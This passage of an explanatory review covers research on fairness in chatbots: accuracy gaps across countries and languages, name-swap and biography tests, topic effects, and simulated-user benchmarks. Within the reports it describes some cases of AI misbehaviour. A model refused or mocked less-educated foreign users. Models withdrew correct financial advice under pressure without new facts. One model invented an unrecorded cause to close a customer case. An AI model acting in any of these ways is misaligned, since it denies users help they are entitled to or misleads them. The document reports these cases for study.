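| Japan | 54.0% | 66.4% (Japanese) |
| Egypt | 58.2% | 64.6% (Arabic) |
| Morocco | 43.4% | 31.2% (Arabic) |
| Sri Lanka | 47.4% | 38.6% (Tamil) |
| Ireland | 60.0% | 41.0% (Irish) |

Part of this may come from the scoring program, which removes accents and word endings and then requires an answer to match a local person's wording. One team had people check its system's Persian answers, and they scored the answers 18 points higher than the program did. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises BLEnD for asking mostly the same questions everywhere with the country's name changed, which leaves out whatever matters in only one country.

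### Separating the country from the language

A Nigerian who asks about Nigeria in Yoruba may get a wrong answer because the model lacks the fact or because it handles Yoruba badly. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by asking 100 questions about population and health statistics for three countries in five languages. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models in two of the languages.

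| Questions about | In English | In Yoruba | Share of the English score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 56% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 56% |

The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66% to 79% on the United States and Britain in English, but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria.

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters much more than language. In English, scores fall 30 points when the questions switch from American to Nigerian. Switching from English to Yoruba lowers scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points, but the models scored only 20 points on those questions in English. On American questions, the switch to Yoruba lowers scores by 24 points. As a share of the original score, changing the country removes about 60% and changing the language removes 44% to 47%. Missing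 knowledge is still the larger problem on average, but by much less than comparing 30 points with 9 suggests.

A narrower gap can also be mistaken for progress towards equality when the models do worse on both countries. The gap between the United States and Nigeria narrows from 30 points in English to about 15 in Yoruba, but the ratio barely changes, from 0.40 to 0.42.

The Nigerian questions may also have been harder. The answers to 81 of them come from the report of a single 2024 survey, so a model that learned little from that report would get most of the questions wrong. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the survey's recency doesn't explain the poor results, because the models did equally badly on the 2006 census, but only three questions cover it.

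The type of fact makes an even bigger difference. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 another 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It answered 96% correctly on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. An evaluator who tested only capitals and landmarks would overestimate its accuracy on questions about Africa. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the statistics are hard to learn because they are in tables in PDF reports, and they recommend letting models look them up.

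### When chatbots can search

Web search can also create gaps in accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on each of six regional BBC services, 2,100 in total. Average accuracy was 79% on the Hindi service and 89% to 91% on the other five. Every chatbot scored lowest on Hindi.

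| Chatbot | Best service | Hindi | Gap | Ratio | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 points | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.4% | 88.0% | 9.4 points | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 98.0% | 86.0% | 12.0 points | 0.88 | 7.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 82.0% | 13.7 points | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 75.4% | 13.2 points | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 54.6% | 19.7 points | 0.73 | 1.8 |

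GPT-4o mini is the least fair by the gap, the ratio and the worst-group score, but the fairest by the ratio of failure rates. The ratio of failure rates is also unstable when a model makes very few mistakes. Grok 4 got 7 of its 350 Russian questions wrong and 49 of its 350 Hindi ones. Three more mistakes in Russian would have cut its ratio of failure rates from 7.0 to 4.9.

French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so the Hindi gap isn't a general penalty for languages other than English. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the Hindi gap to search. When asked in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site, and English sources sometimes gave different figures. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. An answer based on the English figure counted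 as wrong, although the test doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

An experiment without search supports this explanation. GPT-5's score fell by about 31 points to roughly 58% on the American and Canadian questions, but by only 15 points to roughly 60% on the Hindi ones. It therefore did worse in Hindi only when it could search.

The mix of stories also contributed to the gap. BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location. Someone asking from India might get more Hindi sources, and better answers, than the researchers did.

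## The same question from different people

A counterfactual pair is two test inputs that are identical except for one attribute, such as the user's name. Unlike the country tests, it keeps the question the same and varies the user.

Suppose someone asks what starting salary to request for a job as a software engineer. The evaluator stores a note that the user's name is Emily and records the model's answer, then changes the name to Matthew and asks again. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so the evaluator repeats this many times with many names and compares the averages. If the model suggests an average of $90,000 for women's names and $95,000 for men's names, the names caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

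That is stronger evidence than a comparison of real users, but it shows only the effect of the cue, and people reveal who they are in many ways besides their names.

### Early tests that swapped words

In *Does Gender Matter?* (2019), Liu, Dacon and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on dialogue models. They made 300,000 pairs of Twitter messages by replacing words such as "he" or "husband" with "she" or "wife". For race, they made another 300,000 pairs by replacing standard English words with African American English ones, such as "this" with "dis". They defined a model as fair on a given measure if its replies to the original messages and its replies to the altered ones have the same average score.

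They tested two small models trained on Twitter conversations. One wrote its own replies and the other picked replies from a stored list. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic detector marked as offensive.

| | Male words | Female words | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Model that picked replies | 21.1% | 23.8% | 12.4% | 16.4% |

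With so many pairs, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The first model gave positive replies to 2.62% of the male versions and 2.53% of the female ones, and that gap of 0.09 percentage points was significant. A significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too small for anyone to notice.

Changing "he" to "she" changes the gender of the person being discussed, who is usually not the user. For example, a man may write about his sister. The test therefore shows how the models talked about women more than how they treated female users.

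Liu and colleagues removed the gender gap by training the first model to represent "he" and "she" almost identically, which made its rate of offensive replies 22.98% for both versions. But a model that doesn't distinguish the two words would presumably do poorly in any conversation where the difference matters.

### OpenAI's study of names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, moved the cue from the message to the user. It defines first-person fairness as fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Earlier research had mostly tested fairness toward people whom a model judges, such as job applicants. The two kinds of request differ so much that when the team mixed chat messages with test questions about loans, housing and similar decisions, a clustering program separated them almost perfectly without source labels. A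 model that passes a hiring test may therefore still treat its own users unequally.

The researchers chose names as the cue because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, usually through its memory feature. They took the first message from real chats and generated new replies with different names in memory. For gender, they used 30 common American names, each belonging to one sex at least 98% of the time. They used separate lists of names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans.

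One public message was a request for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user was called Anthony, but only about half the time when the user was called Ashley.

The researchers showed GPT-4o a message and two replies, without identifying which name had received which, and asked it to judge whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. An earlier version of the instructions included who had received each reply, and GPT-4o labeled almost any difference a stereotype, even after the researchers swapped the genders.

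Some pairs will match a stereotype by luck, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

net stereotype rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose Ashley gets education projects 50% of the time and Anthony 5%, both get engineering projects otherwise, and the judge marks every mismatch. Ashley gets education and Anthony engineering in 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5%, so the net rate is 45%. If both got education projects half the time, the net rate would be 25% − 25% = 0, which is correct because the name would have no effect.

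Few real messages resemble this one. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company's summary of the study, reports an overall harmful stereotype rate of around 0.1%. The team had GPT-4o sort messages into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as "write cover letter" within employment. Story writing had the highest rate of gender stereotypes, probably because story requests leave many choices to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst of the six models tested, and all the newer ones stayed below 1% on every task. The 66 tasks cover only about a third of messages.

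The study found no significant difference in the quality of replies. GPT-4o rated replies to 100,000 random chats on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and the scores differed by less than 0.1% between genders and by at most 0.15% between races. Because this comparison pools all kinds of chats, it could miss a gap on a single task such as immigration advice.

The judge also described harmless differences. It generated short descriptions of how replies differed in small batches of pairs, then checked each description against all the pairs. Replies to users with female names gave the simpler explanation in 53% of pairs, and replies to users with male names used more technical terms in 53%, where 50% would mean no difference. Stories for users with female names more often had a female main character. Human raters agreed only weakly with the judge on features such as simple language,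 so these descriptions are better treated as hypotheses to check.

### What reduced the stereotypes, and how far to trust the judge

Eloundou and colleagues also tested versions of four models from before the stage of training in which developers reward good answers. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, this stage cut the stereotype rate to about a fifth of its earlier level, ranging from 8% of that level for GPT-4o mini to 37% for GPT-4 Turbo.

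One user typed only "What is 44:4". Before the later training, GPT-4o mini told Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both of them that 44 divided by 4 is 11. In this case, training the model to answer correctly also removed the stereotype, since the question has only one right answer. Some bias remained in stories, perhaps because they have no right answer.

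The stereotype rates depend on the judge, so the team had people rate about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the human average and how often the two agreed in direction. The last column gives the correlation when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the judge.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o, correlation | GPT-4o, same direction | Llama, correlation |
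|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

GPT-4o detected less racial stereotyping than gender stereotyping. But it was also worse at recognising what people considered a racial stereotype, so the low rates for race are weak evidence that ChatGPT treats racial groups alike. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That holds for three of the comparisons, but for Hispanic names, Llama's correlation with human ratings was twice as high as GPT-4o's.

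The main objection to the study is that names are a narrow cue. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups differ in how they write and what they ask about, and that changing a name can't show how a model responds to those differences. They also tested a more direct cue, comparing users who had written "I live in Canada" with users who had written "I'm a woman. I live in Canada". Across 12 tasks, the stereotype ratings correlated almost perfectly with those for names (0.98). Profiles that mentioned a hearing or visual impairment made little difference on most tasks but more on career advice. Neither test changed how the request itself was written.

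### Biographies

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short biographies that could carry several cues at once before multiple-choice questions. One described Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, speaks imperfect English and likes fishing and old cars. In one experiment, the biographies varied only in education and country. The table gives the share of correct answers to 1,000 school science questions.

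| | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's score barely changed for an educated Iranian, fell by about 4 points for a less educated American, and fell by 26 points for a less educated Iranian. Testing education and nationality separately would have missed most of that 26-point drop.

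Llama's accuracy dropped by at least 11 points with every biography, and it was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Most of the drop seems to come from including any biography at all. An evaluator who compared only the less educated Iranian biography with no biography would have attributed the drop to the user's identity instead.

Across the experiments, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, and users with no biography 3.6% of the time. It declined to tell one less educated foreign user when ovulation occurs, because the question was unrelated to fishing and cars, although it answered other users correctly. The researchers judged the language condescending or mocking in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In several of the quoted replies, Claude writes in broken English and refers to "my village", so it may sometimes have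 mistaken the biography for a character to play, though the user would still have gone without an answer.

Real users rarely introduce themselves like Alexei, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures that may exaggerate the effect. The models they tested are also old, but the problem had not disappeared in somewhat newer ones. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these newer models on telling true medical claims from false ones. Cues to the user's age, gender or race significantly affected accuracy in 6 of 18 combinations of cue and attribute.

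### Past conversations

Chatbots more often learn about users from what those users have already written. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations from the PRISM dataset, whose participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before questions about medical care, the law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. A doctor had checked that the right answers to the medical questions didn't depend on who was asking.

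Kearney and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and both responded differently to different groups. In some of the five areas, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. The researchers attribute this to the models inferring users' identities from the way they write.

The figure of "more than half the questions" makes the effect seem larger than it was. The researchers counted a question if the probability of "yes" changed reliably, even when the model's answer would have stayed the same. For medicine and law, they had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences have the most effect. The largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year.

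The design also left the cause of the differences unclear. The researchers controlled for whether participants could choose any subject or were told to discuss values or something controversial, but not for the subject itself. If younger people talk more about looking for work, a model that responds differently to that subject will treat younger people differently even without information about their age.

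### Topic as a stand-in for identity

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, aimed to separate these explanations. They used the PRISM conversations and 26,521 more from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants lived in India and the United States. After each conversation, they asked 50 questions from each of Kearney and colleagues' five areas. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and recorded the models' answers instead of probabilities.

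Where groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries for the two most distinct groups were $360 apart on average and $571 at most. In the other areas, the average gap between the most distinct groups ranged from 0.75 to 2.5 percentage points, or about one question in 50. Individual conversations had far larger effects. Two conversation histories could lead to salary recommendations $20,000 apart for the same job, and could change the share of "yes" answers by up to 50 percentage points.

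Comparing $360 with $20,000 exaggerates the contrast, because the first is a difference between averages and the second is an extreme among thousands of individual cases. Comparing pairs of users is fairer, and the table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two PRISM participants in a pair.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
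| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two people's salaries differ by $3 to $14 more if they are in different groups, and by $173 to $184 more if they discussed different topics. But two people from the same group who discussed the same topic still got salaries almost $1,500 apart, so most of the variation must come from something the group and topic labels don't capture.

Part of the reason is that PRISM has only 22 topics, all broad, while the Community Alignment Dataset has 560 specific opening messages, such as a request for cafes in Pondicherry. On the latter dataset, a statistical model that used the topic, demographics and many features of the language explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, and the topic was the best predictor. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. Participants were given the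 opening message in three-quarters of the conversations, so the topic's effect can't simply reflect the kind of person who would choose it.

Some effects make no obvious sense. People who had discussed pets were more likely to hear that they should see a doctor.

When people choose their own topics, these effects can lead to gaps between groups. Younger PRISM participants talked more about job hunting, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues call topic a proxy for identity in this sense.

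Their own figures suggest that topic is only a partial explanation. Adding it to the statistical models reduced the measured influence of demographics by only about 14% on average. That average includes the dataset in which most people hadn't chosen their topics, so topic could hardly stand in for identity there, and the reduction may be larger for ordinary chats. Even so, topic explains differences in advice between individuals much better than differences between groups.

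### Do models infer who is asking?

A model can act on a guess about a user's identity only if it can make one. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven attributes of PRISM participants from their conversations. It beat a baseline that always names the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity, it scored 68.4, against 73.2 for the baseline. The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict users' attributes from the internal activity of Llama and Gemma. These usually did better than guessing, but only slightly, so the models' internal activity contains some weak information about who is writing.

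Results differ with other cues to the user's identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, past conversations and plain statements such as "User is a Black male". They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and also asked the models to infer the user's race. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in 99% of cases with a plain statement, 9% to 36% with a name, 10% with dialect and under 2% with a past conversation.

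GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by $1,239 between users it inferred to be Black and users it inferred to be White. The race that the researchers had signalled made a difference of only $238, which was not significant. The $1,239 difference is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to infer a user's race may also have affected its recommendation directly.

A cue can also change the advice without any such inference. OLMo 2, an open model, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. The reading level of the text, which differs between cues, predicted the answers for every model and every kind of advice.

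The best explanation therefore depends on the cue. Kearney and colleagues' explanation fits cases where a user's race or gender is stated outright, but their evidence came from past conversations, from which models seem to infer very little. Topic and style are the better explanation for those conversations.

Different cues can even give opposite results about which group a model favours. In eight of nine combinations of model and kind of advice, Tonneau and colleagues found a significant advantage for Black users with at least one cue and for White users with another, and the same happened with gender. The result from a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Results based on names rarely differed from the majority, but those based on dialect and past conversations often did, so a test that used only names would miss much of the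 disagreement.

Age is another example. Kearney and colleagues found that when past conversations suggested a user was older, models gave lower salaries and were less likely to recommend seeing a doctor. Weeber and colleagues found the opposite when the user's age was stated, with salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and medical attention recommended over 10 points more often. The studies tested different models, so the cue may not be the only reason for the difference.

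Weeber and colleagues also counted how many of 24 combinations of task and attribute showed significant gaps with each cue. A name in the model's background instructions produced gaps in 1 combination, real past conversations in 9, and a statement in the user's message in 20. A developer could therefore report almost no bias or bias nearly everywhere, depending on the cue. Both teams recommend testing several cues, and Tonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting the results for each cue separately.

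### Why the remedies differ

If a model changes its answers based on a user's name or stated identity, its developer can withhold that information when it is irrelevant or train the model to disregard it. Neither step would help a user who is told to seek a lower salary because of an earlier chat about cheap flights.

Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, but this worked only for political questions, as one would expect if the other differences come mostly from topic. To reduce the effect of topic, developers would have to address the conversation itself. They could train the model to give the same answer to a question after many unrelated conversations, or leave out old chats that are irrelevant to a new question. Users can partly protect themselves by asking important questions in a new chat, provided the chatbot doesn't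 carry over memory from earlier ones.

### When a different answer is a better one

All these tests rest on the assumption that the answer should stay the same no matter who asks. That is reasonable for a salary question that already gives the job, city, education and experience, but it can be wrong in medicine. Weeber and colleagues give the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which would not be an emergency for most men but can be a sign of a heart attack in many women. A model that gave both the same reassurance would show no gender gap but would put women in danger.

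People may also want a model to use what they say about themselves. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models react so strongly to such a statement in the user's message because they treat it as a request to tailor the answer. That interpretation is sensible for "I'm 67, which exercises should I do?" but poor if the same person then asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit.

OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to adapt to users' preferences without harmful bias, but a name is a weak guide to preferences. Some women will like getting a story with a heroine, and others will wonder why they keep getting one. Simpler explanations help users who ask for them, but a programmer named Ashley who gets less technical detail than one named Anthony has lost useful information without asking for a simpler answer.

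An evaluator can allow for this by deciding in advance, for each question, whether the attribute should affect the answer. If it shouldn't, any consistent difference counts against the model. If it should, the evaluator needs a separate standard for each answer. The woman with nausea should get a warning about her heart, and Alexei should get an answer in plain English that still tells him when ovulation occurs.

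## Testing with simulated users who want different things

Two people with the same problem may want different kinds of help. One pupil stuck on an equation may want to see it solved, while another wants a hint so they can finish it alone. A model that gives both the same help will fail one of them. Evaluators can test for this with simulated users, which are language models that play the user in a test conversation. Each follows a persona, a profile of the user's needs, knowledge and manner.

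### How a test conversation runs

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in health, coding, maths tutoring, finance, customer service and travel. Each task has a fixed set of facts. In a health task, for example, every simulated patient has the same symptoms, history and test results.

Each simulated patient also gets a private persona card. One card describes someone who is new to medical language, worries about privacy and is short of time. Another describes someone who knows medical terms and volunteers details. The tested model never sees the card, so it has to work out from the messages what the patient wants. The simulated patient doesn't have access to the reference answers or the scoring criteria.

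In five of the six domains, every version of a task starts with the same opening message and the same first reply from the model, so any differences arise later. In maths, each student writes an opening in character. A neutral user, who has the facts but no card, provides a comparison. The conversation ends when the simulated user chooses to stop or the model reaches its reply limit, which ranges from 5 in coding to 25 in maths.

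Deng and colleagues give three separate scores. The task score measures whether the model did the job, for example by writing a program that passes its tests. The needs score measures whether the user got the kind of help they asked for. A need counts only if the user expressed it and the model had a chance to respond. It earns 1 if met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not:

needs score = 100 × credit earned / number of needs counted

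Suppose a traveller's card lists three needs: short replies, a reason for each recommendation, and a chance to approve a booking. The traveller asks for short replies and gets them, asks for a reason and gets a vague one, and never mentions approval. The score is 100 × (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75. Leaving out the third need is fair to the model, which can't see the card, but a model can then score 100 because the user never asked for anything difficult.

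For the third score, a language model reads the transcript and checks whether the simulated user kept to the facts and the card. Outside health, which had a different kind of audit, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed. This shows that the simulated users mostly followed their instructions, but real people might behave differently.

### Which users and models did best

The last column of the table gives the difference in task score between the best-served and worst-served kinds of user, averaged over the 20 models.

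| Domain | Tasks | What the task score measures | Gap between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 132 | Following company policy through to the right ending | 8.98 points |
| Coding | 100 | A program that passes every test | 8.14 points |
| Health | 200 | Covering what a doctor should ask about | 7.02 points |
| Finance | 97 | Points on an expert rubric | 3.09 points |
| Maths | 205 | A correct, properly argued solution | 1.57 points |

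Another 72 tasks cover travel. Deng and colleagues report the travel results separately because the task score gives credit for recording a choice even when the traveller wants to wait.

The gaps are not strictly comparable across topics. Customer service has nine kinds of user and health has six, and the best and worst scores among nine tend to be further apart by chance. In maths, most models scored above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. On the 29 maths problems from a set of olympiad proofs, models averaged only 75%, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 25 with a student who likes examples and on 20 with one who prefers brief hints.

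The models that did best on tasks were not the ones that did best on needs.

| Model | Task score (rank of 20) | Needs score (rank of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.5 (1) | 86.7 (5) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.6 (2) | 84.7 (8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.7 (3) | 91.3 (1) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.6 (15) | 89.1 (2) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.3 (18) | 86.8 (4) |

Deng and colleagues conclude that Claude models lead on tasks and OpenAI models lead on needs. Opus leads Fable by only one point, and in every domain except maths it ran with a higher reasoning setting than most models.

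The needs ranking is less secure, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played most of the users and did most of the grading, and LLM judges tend to favour their own output. In finance, 18 of the models faced the same simulator and judges. The six from OpenAI ranked highest on needs but also had the shortest conversations, so the judges may have been biased or the clients may have preferred brevity. OpenAI's models did not always come first, though, as Fable had the highest needs score in customer service. Coverage was also uneven, with GPT-6 Astra's needs score in coding based on 24 of 600 planned conversations and each Gemini model's based on all 600.

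### Finished tasks and unmet needs

Deng and colleagues scored how well the model met the user's needs in 4,594 coding conversations in which the program passed every test. In 2,014 of them (43.8%), the model left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. The rate was 22% for a professional who wants detailed, carefully documented code and 67% for a user who wants plain language. A learner who prefers examples often asked for a concrete walkthrough, and in 36% of those cases the model didn't fully provide one.

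The 43.8% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose 46 of the 100 coding problems because two models had already passed them while leaving a need unmet. They also had needs scores for only 43% of the planned conversations with a persona.

In maths, a correct solution can be the wrong kind of help. The judge gave models an average of 75.3 for respecting students' preference when they wanted a hint first, compared with 86.6 when they wanted a demonstration. When one student asked for a hint, GPT-6 Luna set up the entire calculation and left only the arithmetic, so the student got the right answer without getting to work out the method.

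A model can also get a high needs score by giving in. In a finance task about hedging, a client challenged the model's recommendation without offering new facts. Of the 17 models that had given the answer the experts preferred, 16 withdrew it, including GPT-6 Astra, which got full marks for meeting the client's needs.

### The patient who volunteers less

In one health task, Claude Opus 5.5 played a doctor seeing a 30-year-old who had had lower-back pain since moving a heavy object. Two simulated users played the patient, and both had the same facts to share. The first was new to medical language and rarely volunteered information. This patient mentioned pain, stiffness and the effects of treatment, and Opus suggested a strained muscle or ligament. The second volunteered examination findings, blood tests and an MRI scan of the joints in the lower spine, and Opus raised joint injury and inflammation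 as possibilities. The consultation scored 55 for coverage with the first patient and 90 with the second.

Deng and colleagues compared an informed, forthcoming patient with a private one who was short of time and new to medical language. All 20 models covered more with the forthcoming patient, by 7.08 points on average. The share of the patient's medical facts that came out in the conversation was also 15.93 points higher.

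A model can do everything the quieter patient asks and still give a poor consultation. When the quieter version of a patient with eyesight problems asked to focus on what to do next, GPT-6 Sol gave some next steps, the conversation ended, and the model scored 27 on coverage. It scored 69 with the forthcoming version of the same patient, and 100 on needs with both. Over all health tasks, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 on needs but 41.0 on coverage.

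Part of the coverage gap comes from the scoring, because the judge can credit points that the patient brought up unprompted, which raises coverage for forthcoming patients. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models make less effort for quiet patients. Quiet patients still get advice based on less information. Deng and colleagues suggest that a model could briefly explain why a question matters and then ask a few specific ones, which would help without making a short conversation long.

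The experiment can't show which trait causes the gap, because the two patients differ in medical knowledge, privacy, patience and willingness to volunteer. Other pairs of patients differ only in how much they trust the doctor, and their average coverage scores were within 0.21 points of each other. This could mean that trust matters little, or that the simulator didn't act it out. The guarded patient showed only 18% of the assigned traits it had a chance to show.

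### The customer whose doubt remains

One of the customer-service personas doubts facts they have just stated and wants the agent to check them. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, says the parcel went to their office, and then wonders whether it went to their home. If the address doesn't affect the refund, the agent can say "no problem" and pay it without telling the customer where the parcel went.

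Models completed 78.7% of the tasks with this customer, more than with any other kind, but the average needs score was the lowest, at 37.1. With customers who were frustrated by a refusal, the needs score was 87.1.

Agents usually checked a fact only if company policy required it. In 12 of the 132 tasks, the customer misremembers something that the company's records contradict. On those tasks, the 14 models whose transcripts Deng and colleagues analysed met the self-doubting customer's need in 108 of 126 scored conversations (86%). On the other 120 tasks, they met it in 208 of 809 (26%), because they tended to accept the customer's correction without checking it. The simulated customer expressed the need in only 56% of valid conversations, often because the task included no fact to doubt. The score therefore leaves out many conversations in which the persona had little effect.

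The largest customer-service gap for any model also involves the self-doubting customer. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.70% of the tasks with this customer and 71.97% with a customer who wants reasons, a gap of 22.73 points. Chance has probably exaggerated this gap, since it is the largest of 560 possible comparisons between two personas for the same model, but it is too large to be only chance.

The gap for customers who wanted reasons came mostly from how their conversations ended, since they did not receive many more wrong decisions. In one task, a company had removed a service from a customer's plan by mistake. All 20 models restored it, and the customer asked why it had happened. Seventeen models said they couldn't tell and transferred the case to a manager. Company policy allows a transfer only after a refusal, so they failed the task. The other three closed the case and passed, including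 Gemini 3.8, which blamed an update that none of the records mentioned. Some real customers would rather talk to a manager than hear an invented reason, so the size of the gap depends partly on how strictly the task score enforces company policy.

### A 30-point gap that came from the grader

Faults in the testing made Grok 4.6 seem to serve one kind of programmer much worse than another. It initially passed 63 of 100 coding tasks for the detailed professional and 93 for a user who likes brief explanations and simple code. The professional's preferences included type annotations, which label the kind of data a program handles. Many of the model's programs for this user began with an instruction that Python accepts only at the top of a file. The grading software inserted its own lines above that instruction, so the programs failed before any test ran. After Deng and colleagues fixed this and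 a related fault, the scores were 92 for the professional and 93 for the other user.

The main results still use the original grades. The fault affected 242 programs across the 20 models. In coding, the detailed professional has the lowest average score, at 81.4% against 89.5% for the best-served user. Each user has 2,000 planned conversations, so the 8.14-point gap is about 160 programs. If most of the 242 programs came from the professional's conversations, the fault could explain most or all of the coding gap.

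### How closely simulated users resemble people

PersonaChatBench has no human participants, so other studies are needed to show whether simulated users are a good substitute for people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a test of airline and retail service agents. They compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, scoring resemblance to human behaviour and judgement from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

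The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The simulated customers also rated the service too generously, and more capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer.

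These simulators are older than GPT-6 Luna, but newer ones have similar problems. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that general assistants told to act as users covered the task well but sounded unnatural, while most models trained specifically as users sounded natural but covered the task poorly. Its own simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the next best. In the narrower setting of conversational search, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, trained a simulator until neither a classifier nor a human reader could tell it from a real user. No prompt they tried achieved this without training, and PersonaChatBench relies on prompts.

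An error that is the same for every persona may not distort comparisons between them. If the simulator is too polite by the same amount in every persona, the extra politeness should largely cancel out when an evaluator subtracts one persona's score from another's. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this idea on survey answers, using six models to predict how people in 12 countries had answered 60 questions. About 58% of the variation in the models' errors was common to all six, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country.

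Comparing two countries removed the constant part of the error, but the average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points. Agreement between simulators is also weak evidence that they are right, since they share so many mistakes. These figures may not carry over to conversations, which are more complex than surveys. In either setting, though, errors cancel only to the extent that the simulator is wrong about every group in the same way.

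### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the errors differ between groups. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the service agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each person did four of 18 tasks.

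The researchers also measured how well results with simulated users predicted results with people. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, measured the size of the gap between the agent's success rates with the two groups at each level, and averaged the gaps. If the agent succeeds with 60% of simulated users and 40% of people at one level, the error at that level is 20 points.

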